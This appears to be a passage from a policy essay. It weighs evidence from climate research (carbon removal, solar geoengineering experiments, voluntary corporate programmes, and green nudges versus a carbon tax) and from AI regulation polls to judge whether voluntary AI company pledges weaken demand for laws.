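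This limits formal substitution in national pledges, but not imagined offsets, which need no pledge. Company announcements add up to more than 5 billion tonnes of removal a year in 2050, but Edwards and colleagues consider their credibility low. In recent years, companies have built only 20% of the capacity they had planned for newer methods.

The gap also shows how slow cuts can lead to more removal. In the scenarios behind the table, gross emissions fall 38% between 2025 and 2035. If ambitious cuts start ten years later, the world has to remove over 150 billion tonnes more by 2100 to get back to 1.5 °C, and spends 68 years above that level instead of 55. C2G's *Carbon Removal*, an essay on mitigation deterrence, says the world will probably need removal because of past denial and delay. A country that cuts slowly will tend to need more removal later, whether or not the prospect of removal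 slowed it down, so a correlation between slow cuts and reliance on removal would be poor evidence of deterrence.

Even the correlation would be hard to establish. Countries generally pledge a net figure, which is emissions minus removals, and Lamb and colleagues had to estimate how much of each pledge was removal. Past data can be unreliable too. Indonesia's 2025 climate plan put its 2019 net land-use emissions at 221 million tonnes, while an official inventory submitted less than a year earlier had put them at 819 million.

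### Has removal made anyone cut less?

No study appears to have shown that carbon removal led a particular country or company to cut its emissions less than it otherwise would have. *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) found broad recognition that deterrence occurs in modelled pathways but disagreement about whether it occurs in the real world. The disagreement is partly about method. Carton and colleagues, like Markusson, McLaren and colleagues (2018), think studying individual beliefs is too narrow and want more kinds of evidence to count.

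Markusson, Buck and colleagues, in *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, introduce European case studies of the industries and institutions that benefit from delay. In Denmark, biochar (charcoal that stores carbon in soil) has a surprisingly large role in climate policy, which helps justify keeping a farming system with many animals. Petrochemical companies describe captured carbon as a future raw material for plastics, which makes it easier to keep producing plastics. EU rules let some carbon absorbed by land offset emissions from sectors such as transport.

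The EU case is the closest to measurable, because one could count the tonnes of transport emissions each government covers through the flexibility. But without that flexibility, governments might have agreed on a weaker target. Similarly, Denmark may have protected its livestock farmers with a promise of biochar, or it may have intended to protect them anyway and used biochar as a convenient justification. Markusson, Buck and colleagues say that deterrence is too entangled with its surroundings to isolate as a single piece of evidence. If they are right, the case studies can't show what would have happened without removal.

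Sceptics point out that weak climate policy is much older than interest in carbon removal. McLaren and colleagues heard this argument in nine workshops they held in 2018 and 2019 with 66 academics, industry representatives, campaigners and others. One participant called removal "a negligible rounding error" beside populism and economic change. Another asked whether Trump even needed an excuse to do nothing about climate change. Others thought removal was too expensive or too limited in scale to replace many emissions cuts.

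The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2026 supports the sceptics. According to Lamb and colleagues, it cut pledged removal in 2050 by about 700 million tonnes a year and could raise net emissions in 2030 by up to a billion tonnes. The government abandoned its pledges on both removal and emissions cuts, so it was hardly relying on removal to avoid cuts.

McLaren and colleagues reply that a promise can delay action even if the technology is small, expensive or never built. This answers the argument about cost, but not the argument that other causes are enough to explain the delay. Most participants in the discussion sessions accepted that deterrence was a real risk, and some sceptics changed their minds during the sessions. But the organisers had written deterrence into every scenario the groups discussed, so the sceptics' change of mind is weak evidence for it. The organisers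 also treated sceptics' objections as possible instances of deterrence, so it is hard to see what a participant could have said that would count against the idea.

The sceptics have shown that governments can delay emissions cuts for reasons unrelated to carbon removal, but they haven't ruled out that removal adds to the delay. It might still do so when a government takes its targets seriously and is looking for a cheaper way to meet them, and the US case provides no evidence about such governments.

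### Why "we need to do both" is not enough

Supporters of removal often respond to concerns about deterrence by saying that the world needs both removal and emissions cuts. *Beyond 'doing both'* argues that this response does little to prevent deterrence because it doesn't specify how much of each is needed. For example, one company that trades in removal credits compares the climate to an overflowing bath, where someone must turn off the tap and unplug the drain, without indicating which matters more. In the cost-effective scenarios that Edwards and colleagues reviewed, emissions cuts account for at least 80% of the effort to reach net zero.

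Markusson and colleagues want people who promote carbon removal to give numbers, where they can, for its limits and for the amount and timing of the emissions cuts still needed. They also want promoters to say which remaining emissions are essential enough to justify using removal. This would make it easier to notice when a plan relies too heavily on removal. Their argument rests on a collection of published statements, not on a test of whether better wording changes policy, and they agree that wording alone won't solve the problem.

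Separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal would do more, because a government could no longer use extra removal to make up for smaller cuts. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and promises to bring its net emissions down to 10. With that single target, it could cut 80 and remove 10, or cut 60 and remove 30. With separate targets of 80 for cuts and 10 for removal, the second option would miss the target for cuts. If removal failed completely, the first option would leave emissions at 20, and the second would leave them at 40.

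Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, also favour separate requirements for cuts and near-term removal, which they say could help prevent deterrence while removal grows. Many of the workshop participants liked the idea too. The main objection is cost, since a government gives up the savings from replacing its most expensive cuts with cheaper removal. One participant also argued that removal needs money from polluters who buy it to offset their emissions, because nobody else will pay. A government that expects cheap removal could also set a low target for cuts in the first place, since separate targets only stop it from swapping cuts for removal after the targets are set.

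Lawmakers could apply a version of the same rule to AI by deciding what a law should require as if no company had made a pledge. In the earlier pledge example, this means setting the value of the pledge, *p*, to zero, which removes displacement. However, the rule would also disregard whatever the pledge does achieve. Lawmakers looking for a reason not to act would also have no interest in adopting it.

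Nobody can yet calculate an AI equivalent of McLaren's worst case. He had rough figures for the amount of carbon removal projected in models, the share of it that replaced emissions cuts, and the warming the extra carbon would cause. An AI estimate would require identifying which laws the voluntary pledges put at risk and how much harm each missing law would allow, and no comparable figures exist for either.

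## Experiments on whether climate technologies weaken support for emissions cuts

Experiments can come closer than models or case studies to showing how much people would support emissions cuts if they hadn't heard about a climate technology. A researcher picks some people at random to read about carbon removal or solar geoengineering, tells the others nothing about it, and compares how strongly the two groups support emissions cuts. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between them probably comes from the text. The studies differ mainly in what they measure, which may be opinions in a survey, small actions such as donations, or choices in a game played for money.

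### Opinions in surveys

An early survey pointed towards deterrence. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues gave 984 US adults information about different forms of carbon removal. Some of the texts made climate change seem less threatening, which in turn lowered support for policies to cut emissions. The researchers controlled what people read but not how threatened they felt, so the evidence that the texts reduced perceived threat is stronger than the evidence that reduced threat lowered policy support.

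The same four researchers later ran two more experiments, reported in *Moral hazard or not?* (2022), and mostly found no effect. They tested whether earlier results disagreed because only some texts described the damage from climate change. The first experiment, part of a national survey, tested a message about carbon removal alone. The second varied whether people read about removal, climate damage, both or neither. The first gave a hint of a very small deterrent effect, which depended on whether the analysis accounted for political ideology. Neither showed crowding in. Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support* (2022) quotes Sol Hart, one of the four, as saying that communicators "shouldn't be overly concerned" about the effect.

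For solar geoengineering, the clearest sign of deterrence in a survey comes from a 2019 study by Kaitlin Raimi, another of the four, and colleagues. Americans became less supportive of emissions cuts after reading a very optimistic description suggesting that little else would be needed. Later papers differ on whether the study's milder descriptions had the same effect. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) summarises the study as finding a decline under every description, with varying size and significance. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a more moderate text had no such effect.

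Antoan and colleagues then ran their own survey of 2,509 US residents, registering their analysis plan in advance. Everyone first read how carbon emissions warm the planet. One group read nothing more, one read about the need to cut emissions, one read about the benefits and risks of solar geoengineering, and one read both texts. All four groups then rated eight policies, including a carbon tax, stricter fuel standards and subsidies for renewable energy.

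None of the texts changed average support by a statistically significant amount. The largest estimate, for people who read both texts, was an increase of 0.053 standard deviations, which would move a typical respondent from the 50th percentile of support to about the 52nd. Among people who began with little or no concern about global warming, the solar text seemed to raise support by 0.12 standard deviations, but the difference between their response and everyone else's narrowly missed statistical significance.

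About 70% of people who saw the solar text later recognised that some experts consider the method promising, compared with about 20% of the others. So inattention doesn't explain the lack of an effect on policy support, though one short text only weakly resembles years of public debate.

### Donations, clicks and sign-ups

People can say they support a carbon tax without giving anything up, so some researchers have measured what people do. The earliest controlled experiment of this kind was a 2016 study that Christine Merk and two colleagues ran with about 650 people in Germany. Participants could spend their own money on carbon offsets, which pay for emissions reductions elsewhere. Those who had read about solar geoengineering were willing to pay more than those who had not, an effect called crowding in. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*,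 Merk and Wagner tentatively attribute this result to fear of the technology. Antoan and colleagues caution that the study's main analysis adjusted for answers participants gave after reading the text, which can bias the comparison even though participants were randomly assigned to groups.

To keep their American participants from guessing the study's purpose, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo described it as a study of current topics and had everyone read about abortion, gene editing and one other subject. That subject was solar geoengineering for some, ordinary emissions cuts for others and racism for the rest. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts and could keep the money or give it to a climate charity or another charity. They could also click on links to real petitions, one of them about climate change. The final sample was 2,284 people.

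| Text read | Solar geoengineering | Emissions cuts | Racism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donated to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

Compared with the text on racism, the solar text had no significant effect on any of the four measures. Failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also calculated how large an effect they could rule out. The solar text changed the share of people who donated to the climate charity by less than 5 percentage points, and the share who clicked on the petition by less than 6.

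They describe their study as the best available evidence that the effect is absent or negligible. But only about 15% of people donated, and the study's bounds don't rule out a fall of 4 percentage points, which would have lost the charity more than a quarter of its donors. A fall of that size is unlikely because the actual estimate was slightly positive, but the range is wide for an effect described as negligible.

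The table also shows that people who read about solar geoengineering reported a weaker intention to cut their own emissions than people who read about emissions cuts (3.25 against 3.45), a difference that was significant in an additional analysis. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo don't count this as moral hazard, because the solar group's intention was no lower than that of the group that read about racism. That is the right comparison if solar geoengineering is simply added to what people hear about climate change, but the 0.2-point difference matters if it replaces some of what they would have heard about emissions cuts.

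Merk and Wagner's Facebook experiments raise the same problem on a much larger scale. In three experiments in 2018 and 2019, they paid for ads on behalf of a large US environmental group, and about 340,000 users saw them. In the first, they counted how many people "liked" the group's page after seeing an ad about either solar geoengineering or clean technology. It made no significant difference whether the ad presented the technology as part of a "rational" policy, a "sensible" policy or a technological fix.

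Two versions of an ad with a "madmen" image did get different reactions from users interested in the environment. One version attacked "Big Oil" for making excuses against climate action, and the other called solar geoengineering the industry's latest excuse. Mentioning solar geoengineering raised likes among conservatives by 0.61 percentage points and lowered them among liberals by 0.74. Merk and Wagner attribute this mostly to the version without solar geoengineering, which liberals particularly liked and conservatives disliked.

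In the second experiment, five ads asked people to sign up for the group's newsletter. The control ad was about cutting emissions. The two "complement" ads described carbon removal or solar geoengineering as something that leaves the root cause untouched, and told people not to be distracted by it. The two "substitute" ads said the technology limits climate change without the need to cut emissions. The table gives the share of users who signed up.

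| Ad | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions cuts only | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Removal, complement | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Removal, substitute | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Solar, complement | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Solar, substitute | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

Among liberals, sign-ups were 36% to 57% lower with every ad that mentioned either technology, and all four differences were clearly significant. The falls among moderates were also large, though the evidence for the solar ads was weaker. The falls among conservatives were not significant. These results are odd for a paper with "little effect" in its title. Merk and Wagner acknowledge in the text that engagement with climate action was crowded out here, but their abstract reports little to no support for crowding out or crowding in.

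Their caution is still defensible, because sign-ups reflect attention as well as support. The ads about removal and solar geoengineering had to explain an unfamiliar technology, which may have led people to scroll past them. The substitute ads also asked for help with exploring the technology, so people who ignored them may have wanted emissions cuts even more. This second explanation doesn't apply to the complement ads, which asked for help with emissions cuts, as the control did.

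When Merk and Wagner used almost the same ads to collect likes in the third experiment, most of the pattern disappeared. The ad that presented carbon removal as a substitute still did worse than the control among liberals and conservatives. But among moderates, the ad that warned against being distracted by solar geoengineering did better than the control, at 3.56% against 2.55%. Because the effect depends so much on whether people click a button or type in an email address, it is hard to interpret as a change in how much they care about emissions.

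### Games with a shared loss

Governments have to worry about what others will do with solar geoengineering, unlike a person who reads about it alone. The economists Todd Cherry, Stephan Kroll and David McEvoy built that worry into a game in several experiments.

In Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, four players share 200 tokens, which they can later exchange for money. Suppose each starts with 50. A disaster will destroy all their tokens unless they contribute some to protection, which stands for emissions cuts. Each token contributed is gone, but it protects 1% of what all four have left. If each player contributes 25, the total of 100 gives full protection and everyone keeps their remaining 25. Players who care only about their own tokens prefer to leave some of the contributing to others, so the model predicts that each will contribute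 only 10. Each then has 40 tokens left, of which 40% are protected, and ends up with 16.

Some participants played a version with a second stage. If the group falls short of 100, any single player can deploy solar geoengineering for free. If it works, everyone keeps all their remaining tokens; otherwise, everyone loses everything. Players know the chance of success before they decide how much to contribute.

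For self-interested players who are indifferent to risk, this option can only reduce contributions or leave them unchanged. With a 90% chance of success, a player who contributes nothing can expect to keep 45 of their 50 tokens, so nobody should pay for protection. With a 30% chance, the same player can expect to keep only 15, which is less than 16, so nobody should deploy the technology and contributions should stay at 10.

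The 104 participants did something else.

| Chance that the technology works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 | Players who chose to deploy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No technology | 77.9 | 8% | – |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36% | 15% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 39% | 7% |

Groups contributed more with the risky technology than without it, and they were over four times as likely to protect themselves fully. Contributions fell, although not significantly, when the technology was 90% likely to work.

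Cherry and colleagues suggest that players feared a "rogue actor" who would deploy the technology if the group fell short. The table shows that this fear was reasonable, since 7% of players chose to deploy even when the chance of success was only 10%. If four players decide independently, the chance that at least one deploys is about 25%. When someone does, the technology ruins everyone nine times out of ten.

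The possibility of deployment raises the value of the last few tokens of protection. In a group that has contributed 78 tokens in equal shares, each player ends up with about 24 tokens if nobody can deploy anything, so reaching 100 would add only about 1. If there is a 25% chance of a deployment that will probably fail, each player can expect only about 19, and reaching 100 would add about 6. Reaching 100 also cancels the second stage, so the reckless player never gets to choose whether to deploy.

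*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment, found crowding in, even though the technology could not fail. The 120 students played in groups of three, and each had 100 units of money per round to invest in protection. Players wanted different amounts of solar geoengineering and lost money if they got too much or too little. The highest amount anyone chose applied to everyone, so a player who wanted less could limit the damage only by investing more in protection beforehand.

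Both sets of groups invested about 48 units per player in the first five rounds, when nobody had the technology. Average investment then fell to 41.0 in groups that had it and 32.6 in groups that didn't. Investment usually falls when people repeat such games, and the technology slowed the fall. Players also chose about 25% more geoengineering than was best for the group, so the risk of overuse was real.

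In the newest experiment, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, varied how well the technology worked and how certain its effects were. Having the technology generally raised cooperation on emissions cuts, but cooperation fell significantly as the technology became more effective and more certain. Players who stood to gain most from it tended to pay for less protection, while those it could hurt paid for more.

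This pattern fits the theory of substitutes better than the headline about crowding in does. A poor substitute that someone else can impose on you is a threat. As the substitute improves, it becomes more like carbon removal in the earlier 10-unit example, and people begin to rely on it.

### Fear of solar geoengineering

If fear causes crowding in, carbon removal should cause less of it than solar geoengineering, because planting trees or filtering carbon dioxide out of the air sounds less alarming than dimming the sun. Most of the survey results fit this prediction. Reading about removal made climate change seem less threatening in the 2017 experiment, and the 2022 follow-up found no crowding in. By contrast, in Antoan and colleagues' survey, people who read about solar geoengineering became more pessimistic. Their agreement that failing to cut emissions now could force the world to use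 unproven and harmful technologies rose by 0.195 standard deviations. Their confidence that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts fell by 0.144 standard deviations, while the text on emissions cuts reduced that confidence less.

But the extra pessimism barely affected which policies people supported. Antoan and colleagues suggest that people who already strongly support emissions cuts can't increase their support much. Another possible explanation is that people can find a technology frightening without changing their minds about a carbon tax.

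Of the experiments here, only the Facebook ones tested both technologies with matching messages, and they only partly support the fear explanation. The solar warning increased likes among moderates, while the removal warning did not increase them significantly, as the fear explanation would predict. But in the newsletter experiment, the solar warning produced the fewest sign-ups of any ad among liberals.

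People can also support removal while worrying that it will deter emissions cuts. Sloot and Bostrom (2024), in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, surveyed 2,891 Americans about machines that take carbon dioxide from the air. People who worried more about climate change were more supportive of the machines and also more likely to expect them to prolong the use of fossil fuels. It made little difference whether participants read that the machines were essential or that the need for them depended on future emissions cuts. The survey mostly measured support for removal, so it provides less evidence on whether removal weakens support for cuts.

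### Governments and companies

All of these experiments are open to the objection from McLaren and his colleagues that studying individual beliefs is too narrow a way to look for deterrence. Antoan and colleagues concluded that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research on solar geoengineering, as long as the public gets realistic messages about it. In an online discussion in October 2025, the international relations scholar Olaf Corry called this "a huge leap" and raised an objection similar to McLaren's. He argued that elites will largely decide what happens with solar geoengineering, and that they could use research on it to justify weak emissions cuts whatever the public thinks. He added that most Americans already favour faster cuts, but that this hasn't been enough to bring them about.

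SRM360's *Facts and Myths*, a guide from a solar geoengineering information site, likewise attributes the risk to "powerful actors" who could treat the technology as a reason to slow emissions cuts. A fossil fuel company could delay cuts by persuading a minister that they can wait, without having to convince voters that they are unnecessary.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo anticipated part of this objection. They accept that their results may not apply to decision makers, but argue that decision makers answer to a public that doesn't seem susceptible to moral hazard. This argument is stronger for a visible vote on a carbon tax than for a technical assumption about carbon removal in a national climate plan, which very few voters will read. In the same online discussion, Douglas MacMartin, who works on solar geoengineering, agreed with Corry that polls are a poor guide to policy, and gave US gun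 control as an example. But he doubted that people would see solar geoengineering as a reason to stop cutting emissions, just as they don't see airbags as a reason to run red lights.

The little evidence about people in the role of decision maker is inconsistent. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a 2022 game by Talbot Andrews and colleagues in which "citizens" didn't reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but "policymakers" somewhat expected them to. A legislature could make a similar mistake and set policy based on a public reaction that doesn't happen. Merk and Wagner also cite a 2019 survey by Merk and colleagues in which laypeople showed moral hazard and experts did not. Neither study tested an actual government, and Cherry and colleagues' games didn't include lobbying by an oil industry.

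The objection equally limits what the null results and the results on crowding in can show. If public opinion matters little, public alarm would do little to protect emissions cuts. The objection is also not evidence that governments are deterred from cutting emissions.

For AI pledges, the institutional objection is even more serious. A pledge is aimed at a fairly small number of legislators and officials, and Facebook users' reactions to a climate ad are weak evidence of how those people would respond. The mechanism that best explains crowding in also seems unlikely to apply to pledges. Solar geoengineering frightens people partly because one reckless actor could impose it on everyone, whereas a company's promise to test its systems is meant to reassure. A pledge could still alarm lawmakers if it described in detail the disasters it was supposed to prevent, but none of these experiments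 tested anything like that.

The conditions most like a reassuring pledge are those in which the technology looked safe and effective: the very optimistic text from 2019 and the more reliable versions of geoengineering in the games. In those conditions, crowding in weakened or disappeared, and support for emissions cuts sometimes fell. These results could support the claim that pledges displace laws, but they come from a handful of studies, and the drop in the 2023 game was too small to distinguish from chance. The more numerous null results could support the claim that pledges are harmless, but nearly all of them come from members of the public reading a short text. Climate researchers still disagree about the effect in their own field, so their experiments are weak evidence for either claim about AI.

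## Experiments and polls on whether voluntary action weakens demand for regulation

A few experiments outside AI and geoengineering bear more directly on the question about pledges. In these experiments, the substitute is a company's voluntary programme or a mild policy, and people decide whether they still want a stricter rule.

### Voluntary programmes and environmental rules

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University ran the closest test in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* Most earlier research on corporate influence had looked at lobbying. They suspected that companies could also prevent regulation by restraining themselves a little, because people who would otherwise demand a law might decide they no longer needed one. They ran experiments on three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, government officials and activists, whom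 they reached with help from the conservation group Audubon.

The experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. Participants read about voluntary programmes that differed in breadth (all or only half of the firms in an industry took part) and depth (the measures were demanding or shallow).

Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect depended most on how many firms joined. It was strongest when every firm in the industry did, and then even a shallow programme was enough.

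This is hard to explain if people care only about total pollution. Suppose a law would make each of an industry's ten firms cut 10 units, for a total of 100. If all ten join a shallow programme and cut 3 units each, pollution falls by 30. If five join a demanding programme and cut 8 units each, it falls by 40. Someone who looked only at the remaining gap, as lawmakers do in the earlier pledge example, would find the law slightly less necessary after the demanding programme. The experiments suggest that people would instead find it less necessary after the shallow one.

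Perhaps people think of a law mainly as a way to deal with firms that refuse to act, so once every firm has signed up, there seems to be nobody left to force. It is also much easier to count the firms that have signed up than to judge how demanding the programme is, which requires knowing what the industry could have done instead.

Either explanation would make AI pledges unusually likely to displace laws, because a few signatories can cover most of the field. The White House accord of September 2026 had broad participation but weak commitments. If lawmakers react like the officials in the experiments, six companies that promise very little could do more to hold off a law than three that promise outside testing before every release. Critics who focus on how weak a pledge is may be missing what matters most, which is how much of the field it covers. Chinese developers didn't sign the accord,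 but a US law would also have trouble reaching much of what they do.

The activists' reaction is also relevant to the preemption model of Maxwell and colleagues, in which voluntary cuts prevent a law because consumers decide that organising is no longer worth the effort. Answering a survey took the activists almost no effort, so a wish to avoid campaigning can't fully explain their reaction. Presumably they thought the stricter rule had become less necessary. If so, a voluntary programme could be more effective at preventing a law than the model implies, because it reduces people's desire for the law as well as their willingness to fight for it.

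The results for officials partly address the objection that climate experiments study the wrong people. But Malhotra and colleagues measured what people wanted, not how they voted or which rules they wrote. Real legislators also hear from opponents who call a voluntary programme a sham.

Swiss research offers some support for the idea that voluntary action weakens demand for regulation. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) used a national referendum, in which voters had a real decision to make about rules for how companies behave in other countries. Governments can also combine voluntary action with regulation, an option missed by experiments that offer people only a pledge or a law. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) tested Swiss views of such combinations in a survey experiment, reported in *Citizen preferences on private-public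 co-regulation in environmental governance*.

### When a company's announcement raises support for a law

Voluntary action can also increase demand for regulation. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies on politically contested company practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They started with competing predictions that a company's announcement might either reduce support for a law, because the private sector seems to be handling the problem, or raise it, because people come to see the problem as one that needs a rule.

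Dana and Nadler found that an announcement could raise support, although the effect depended on people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining an issue to the public.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different laws. The Stanford experiments covered rules stricter than what firms were already doing, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the practice companies had just adopted. The same person might support a law requiring cage-free eggs because a large buyer has shown that it is feasible, but oppose a much stricter animal welfare law because that buyer has already done something.

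Real laws based on pledges punish companies that break the promise, bind companies that never made it, and remain in force when a company changes its mind. They may also be easier to pass, since a company that already follows the rule has less reason to fight it. By contrast, the law in the pledge example only copies the pledge and adds no control, so there would be no reason to pass it.

The effect of an AI pledge could therefore depend on which law people have in mind. A promise to let outside experts test AI systems might raise support for a law requiring such tests, but lower support for one requiring a licence to train the most powerful systems. A poll about the testing law alone would then correctly show crowding in, while a poll about licences alone would correctly show displacement.

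Because responses depend on political orientation, averages can also be misleading. If an announcement raised support by 10 points in one party and lowered it by 10 points in another of the same size, a poll of everyone would show no change, but a legislature controlled by one party could still react strongly.

### A green-energy nudge and a carbon tax

A nudge is a policy that steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. In 2019 behavioural scientists at Carnegie Mellon University and Fordham University published six experiments on whether nudges weaken support for stronger policies. Their main nudge would require large electricity companies to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan, but customers could leave. The stronger policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

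In the first experiment, 201 online participants read about both policies, rated them, and then imagined being a policymaker. Some could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them adopted it. The others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% of them adopted the tax. In this second group, 77% adopted the nudge, so at least 22% chose it without the tax.

The next two experiments repeated this with larger samples. Some versions stressed that the tax would raise the price of basic needs such as heating and transport.

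| What participants read about | Support for the tax when it was the only option | Support when the nudge was also an option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax and green nudge, first experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Tax and green nudge, repeat | 72% | 63% |
| Painful tax and green nudge | 46% | 38% |
| Painful tax and green nudge, new sample | 45% | 26% |
| Painful tax and pension nudge | 44% | 44% |

The 15-point fall in the first experiment is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 29 points, and neither of the 8-point falls in the next two rows was statistically significant. The 19-point fall was much clearer. Pooling the environmental results across all six experiments gives a drop of 0.30 standard deviations, far larger than any change in average policy support in Antoan and colleagues' solar geoengineering survey.

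The pension nudge, in the last row of the table, is the most informative case. It would enrol workers in a retirement plan, which does nothing about carbon emissions, and it had no effect on support for the tax. People withdrew support for the tax when something else seemed to deal with the same problem, not simply because they were reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

These experiments test policy substitution more directly than the geoengineering experiments do. Most geoengineering surveys didn't let participants choose the technology. In these experiments, participants decided whether to adopt a particular strong policy, and the only difference between groups was whether they could also choose a weaker one, the nudge. Everyone had read about the nudge, so information about it can't explain the difference in adoption of the strong policy.

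#### Which policy people consider first

The fourth experiment varied the order of the decisions. Support for the tax was 61% among participants who decided on it first, but only 43% among those who had already decided on the nudge. Support for expanding Social Security, the US public pension system, similarly fell from 59% to 41% when participants had already decided on a pension nudge.

The order made no significant difference to support for either nudge. About 86% of people supported the green one whether they considered it before or after the tax. Only the weaker policy reduced support for the other. This is a bad sign for AI regulation, because a company can usually publish a pledge much faster than a legislature can pass a law, so lawmakers will often consider the pledge first.

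The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 641 alumni of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school, just over half of whom had held jobs that involved public policy. Considering the nudge first lowered support for the carbon tax from 76% to 59%. Support for the Social Security expansion fell from 64% to 54%, which was not quite statistically significant. Among alumni with policymaking experience, both falls were statistically significant.

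Training in public policy therefore didn't prevent the effect. But the experiment is limited as evidence about legislators, because only 14% of the alumni the researchers contacted completed it and an imaginary policymaker faces no pressure from donors, a party leader or voters.

#### What removes the effect

In the final experiment, 70% supported the tax when they considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first, a gap that was only marginally significant. A third group also considered the nudge first, but learned that it would have only a small effect on total emissions, and 72% supported the tax. A fourth group learned that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes, and 73% supported it. Both groups were significantly more supportive than the group that considered the nudge first without extra information.

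These results fit the pledge example well. Telling people that the nudge does little lowers *p*, the control that the substitute seems to provide. Telling them that other taxes could fall lowers *K*, the downside of the stronger measure. Both changes should lead more people to support the stronger measure, and both did.

The disclosure did not significantly affect support for the nudge, which was 82% without the disclosure and 79% with it. So it seems possible to be honest about a measure's weakness without losing much support for it.

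But honesty might not be enough, since the law in the pledge example can fail even when nobody overrates the pledge. Information helped in the nudge experiments partly because participants had misjudged the policies. In the first experiment, they rated the nudge as about as effective as the tax, although the tax would reduce emissions far more. However, even people who knew the tax was more effective became less likely to adopt it when they could have the nudge. Similarly, a legislator who knows that a pledge is weak but wants to avoid a fight over a law may be less likely to support the law when the pledge is available.

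The disclosure would also be harder to write for AI. Energy researchers can estimate how much a default electricity plan reduces emissions. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much a pledge reduces the risk from AI, so a warning that the pledge "does little" would be one side's opinion.

The nudge is also an imperfect model of a pledge because a government imposes it on electricity companies, so people don't need to trust the companies to keep a promise. Distrust might make an AI pledge a less attractive substitute, but a pledge needs no legislation, which could make it more attractive to people who dislike regulation.

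### What polls on AI regulation measure

If people strongly prefer that governments, not companies, make the rules for AI, a company's pledge may not satisfy them. The best international evidence on this preference comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair.

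The proposals varied at random in three features: their purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would develop them (government authorities or technology firms), and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Randomising the features lets researchers measure how much each one affects people's choices.

People preferred proposals meant to promote safety over those meant to promote innovation by 12 percentage points, but preferred proposals developed by government authorities over those developed by technology firms by only about 3 points. Those figures include pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose or the same developer. When the purposes differed, people chose the safety proposal roughly 61% of the time, and when the developers differed, they chose the government proposal about 53% of the time.

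| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preferred developer of the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 5.59 | Government |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Government |
| United States | 5.40 | Government |
| Germany | 5.30 | Government |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Technology firms, slightly |
| South Africa | 5.07 | No clear preference |
| India | 4.77 | No clear preference |

The preference for government also depended on what AI was used for. It was clear for AI in policing and warfare, but not for AI at work.

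Even the overall 3-point preference for government may overstate how much people care before they have thought about it. Each person made three choices about each of three uses of AI, one use at a time, in random order. Compared with the first set of choices, the preference for government was about 4 points stronger in the second and about 3 points stronger in the third. If the average was 3 points, the preference in the first set must have been less than 1 point. The preference for safety didn't change significantly with the order.

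The wording of the survey doesn't quite support the reading that people want protection from AI and don't much mind who provides it. The question was about "the actors developing the proposed regulation", so even the proposals from technology firms were for regulation of some kind. Participants could have imagined companies writing technical standards that a government then enforced, and the survey didn't describe a promise that a company could abandon. If people really didn't mind who protected them, displacement would be easier, since they would be unlikely to reject a company's offer of enough safety just because it came from a company.

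The survey also found that elites, meaning people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, preferred government over technology firms more strongly than others did, although they cared less about putting safety before innovation. Most legislators belong to this group, so they might be harder to satisfy with a pledge than the public as a whole. However, Lundgren and Tallberg didn't plan the comparison between elites and others in advance, and it is much easier to prefer government rules in a survey than to pass them.

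#### Trust in companies

A pledge might reduce demand for a law by making people trust AI companies more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggested that trust in AI companies affects support for regulation mostly by changing how risky people think AI is. Once the analysis controlled for perceived risk, trust in the company no longer had a significant relationship with support for stronger regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant relationship between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI.

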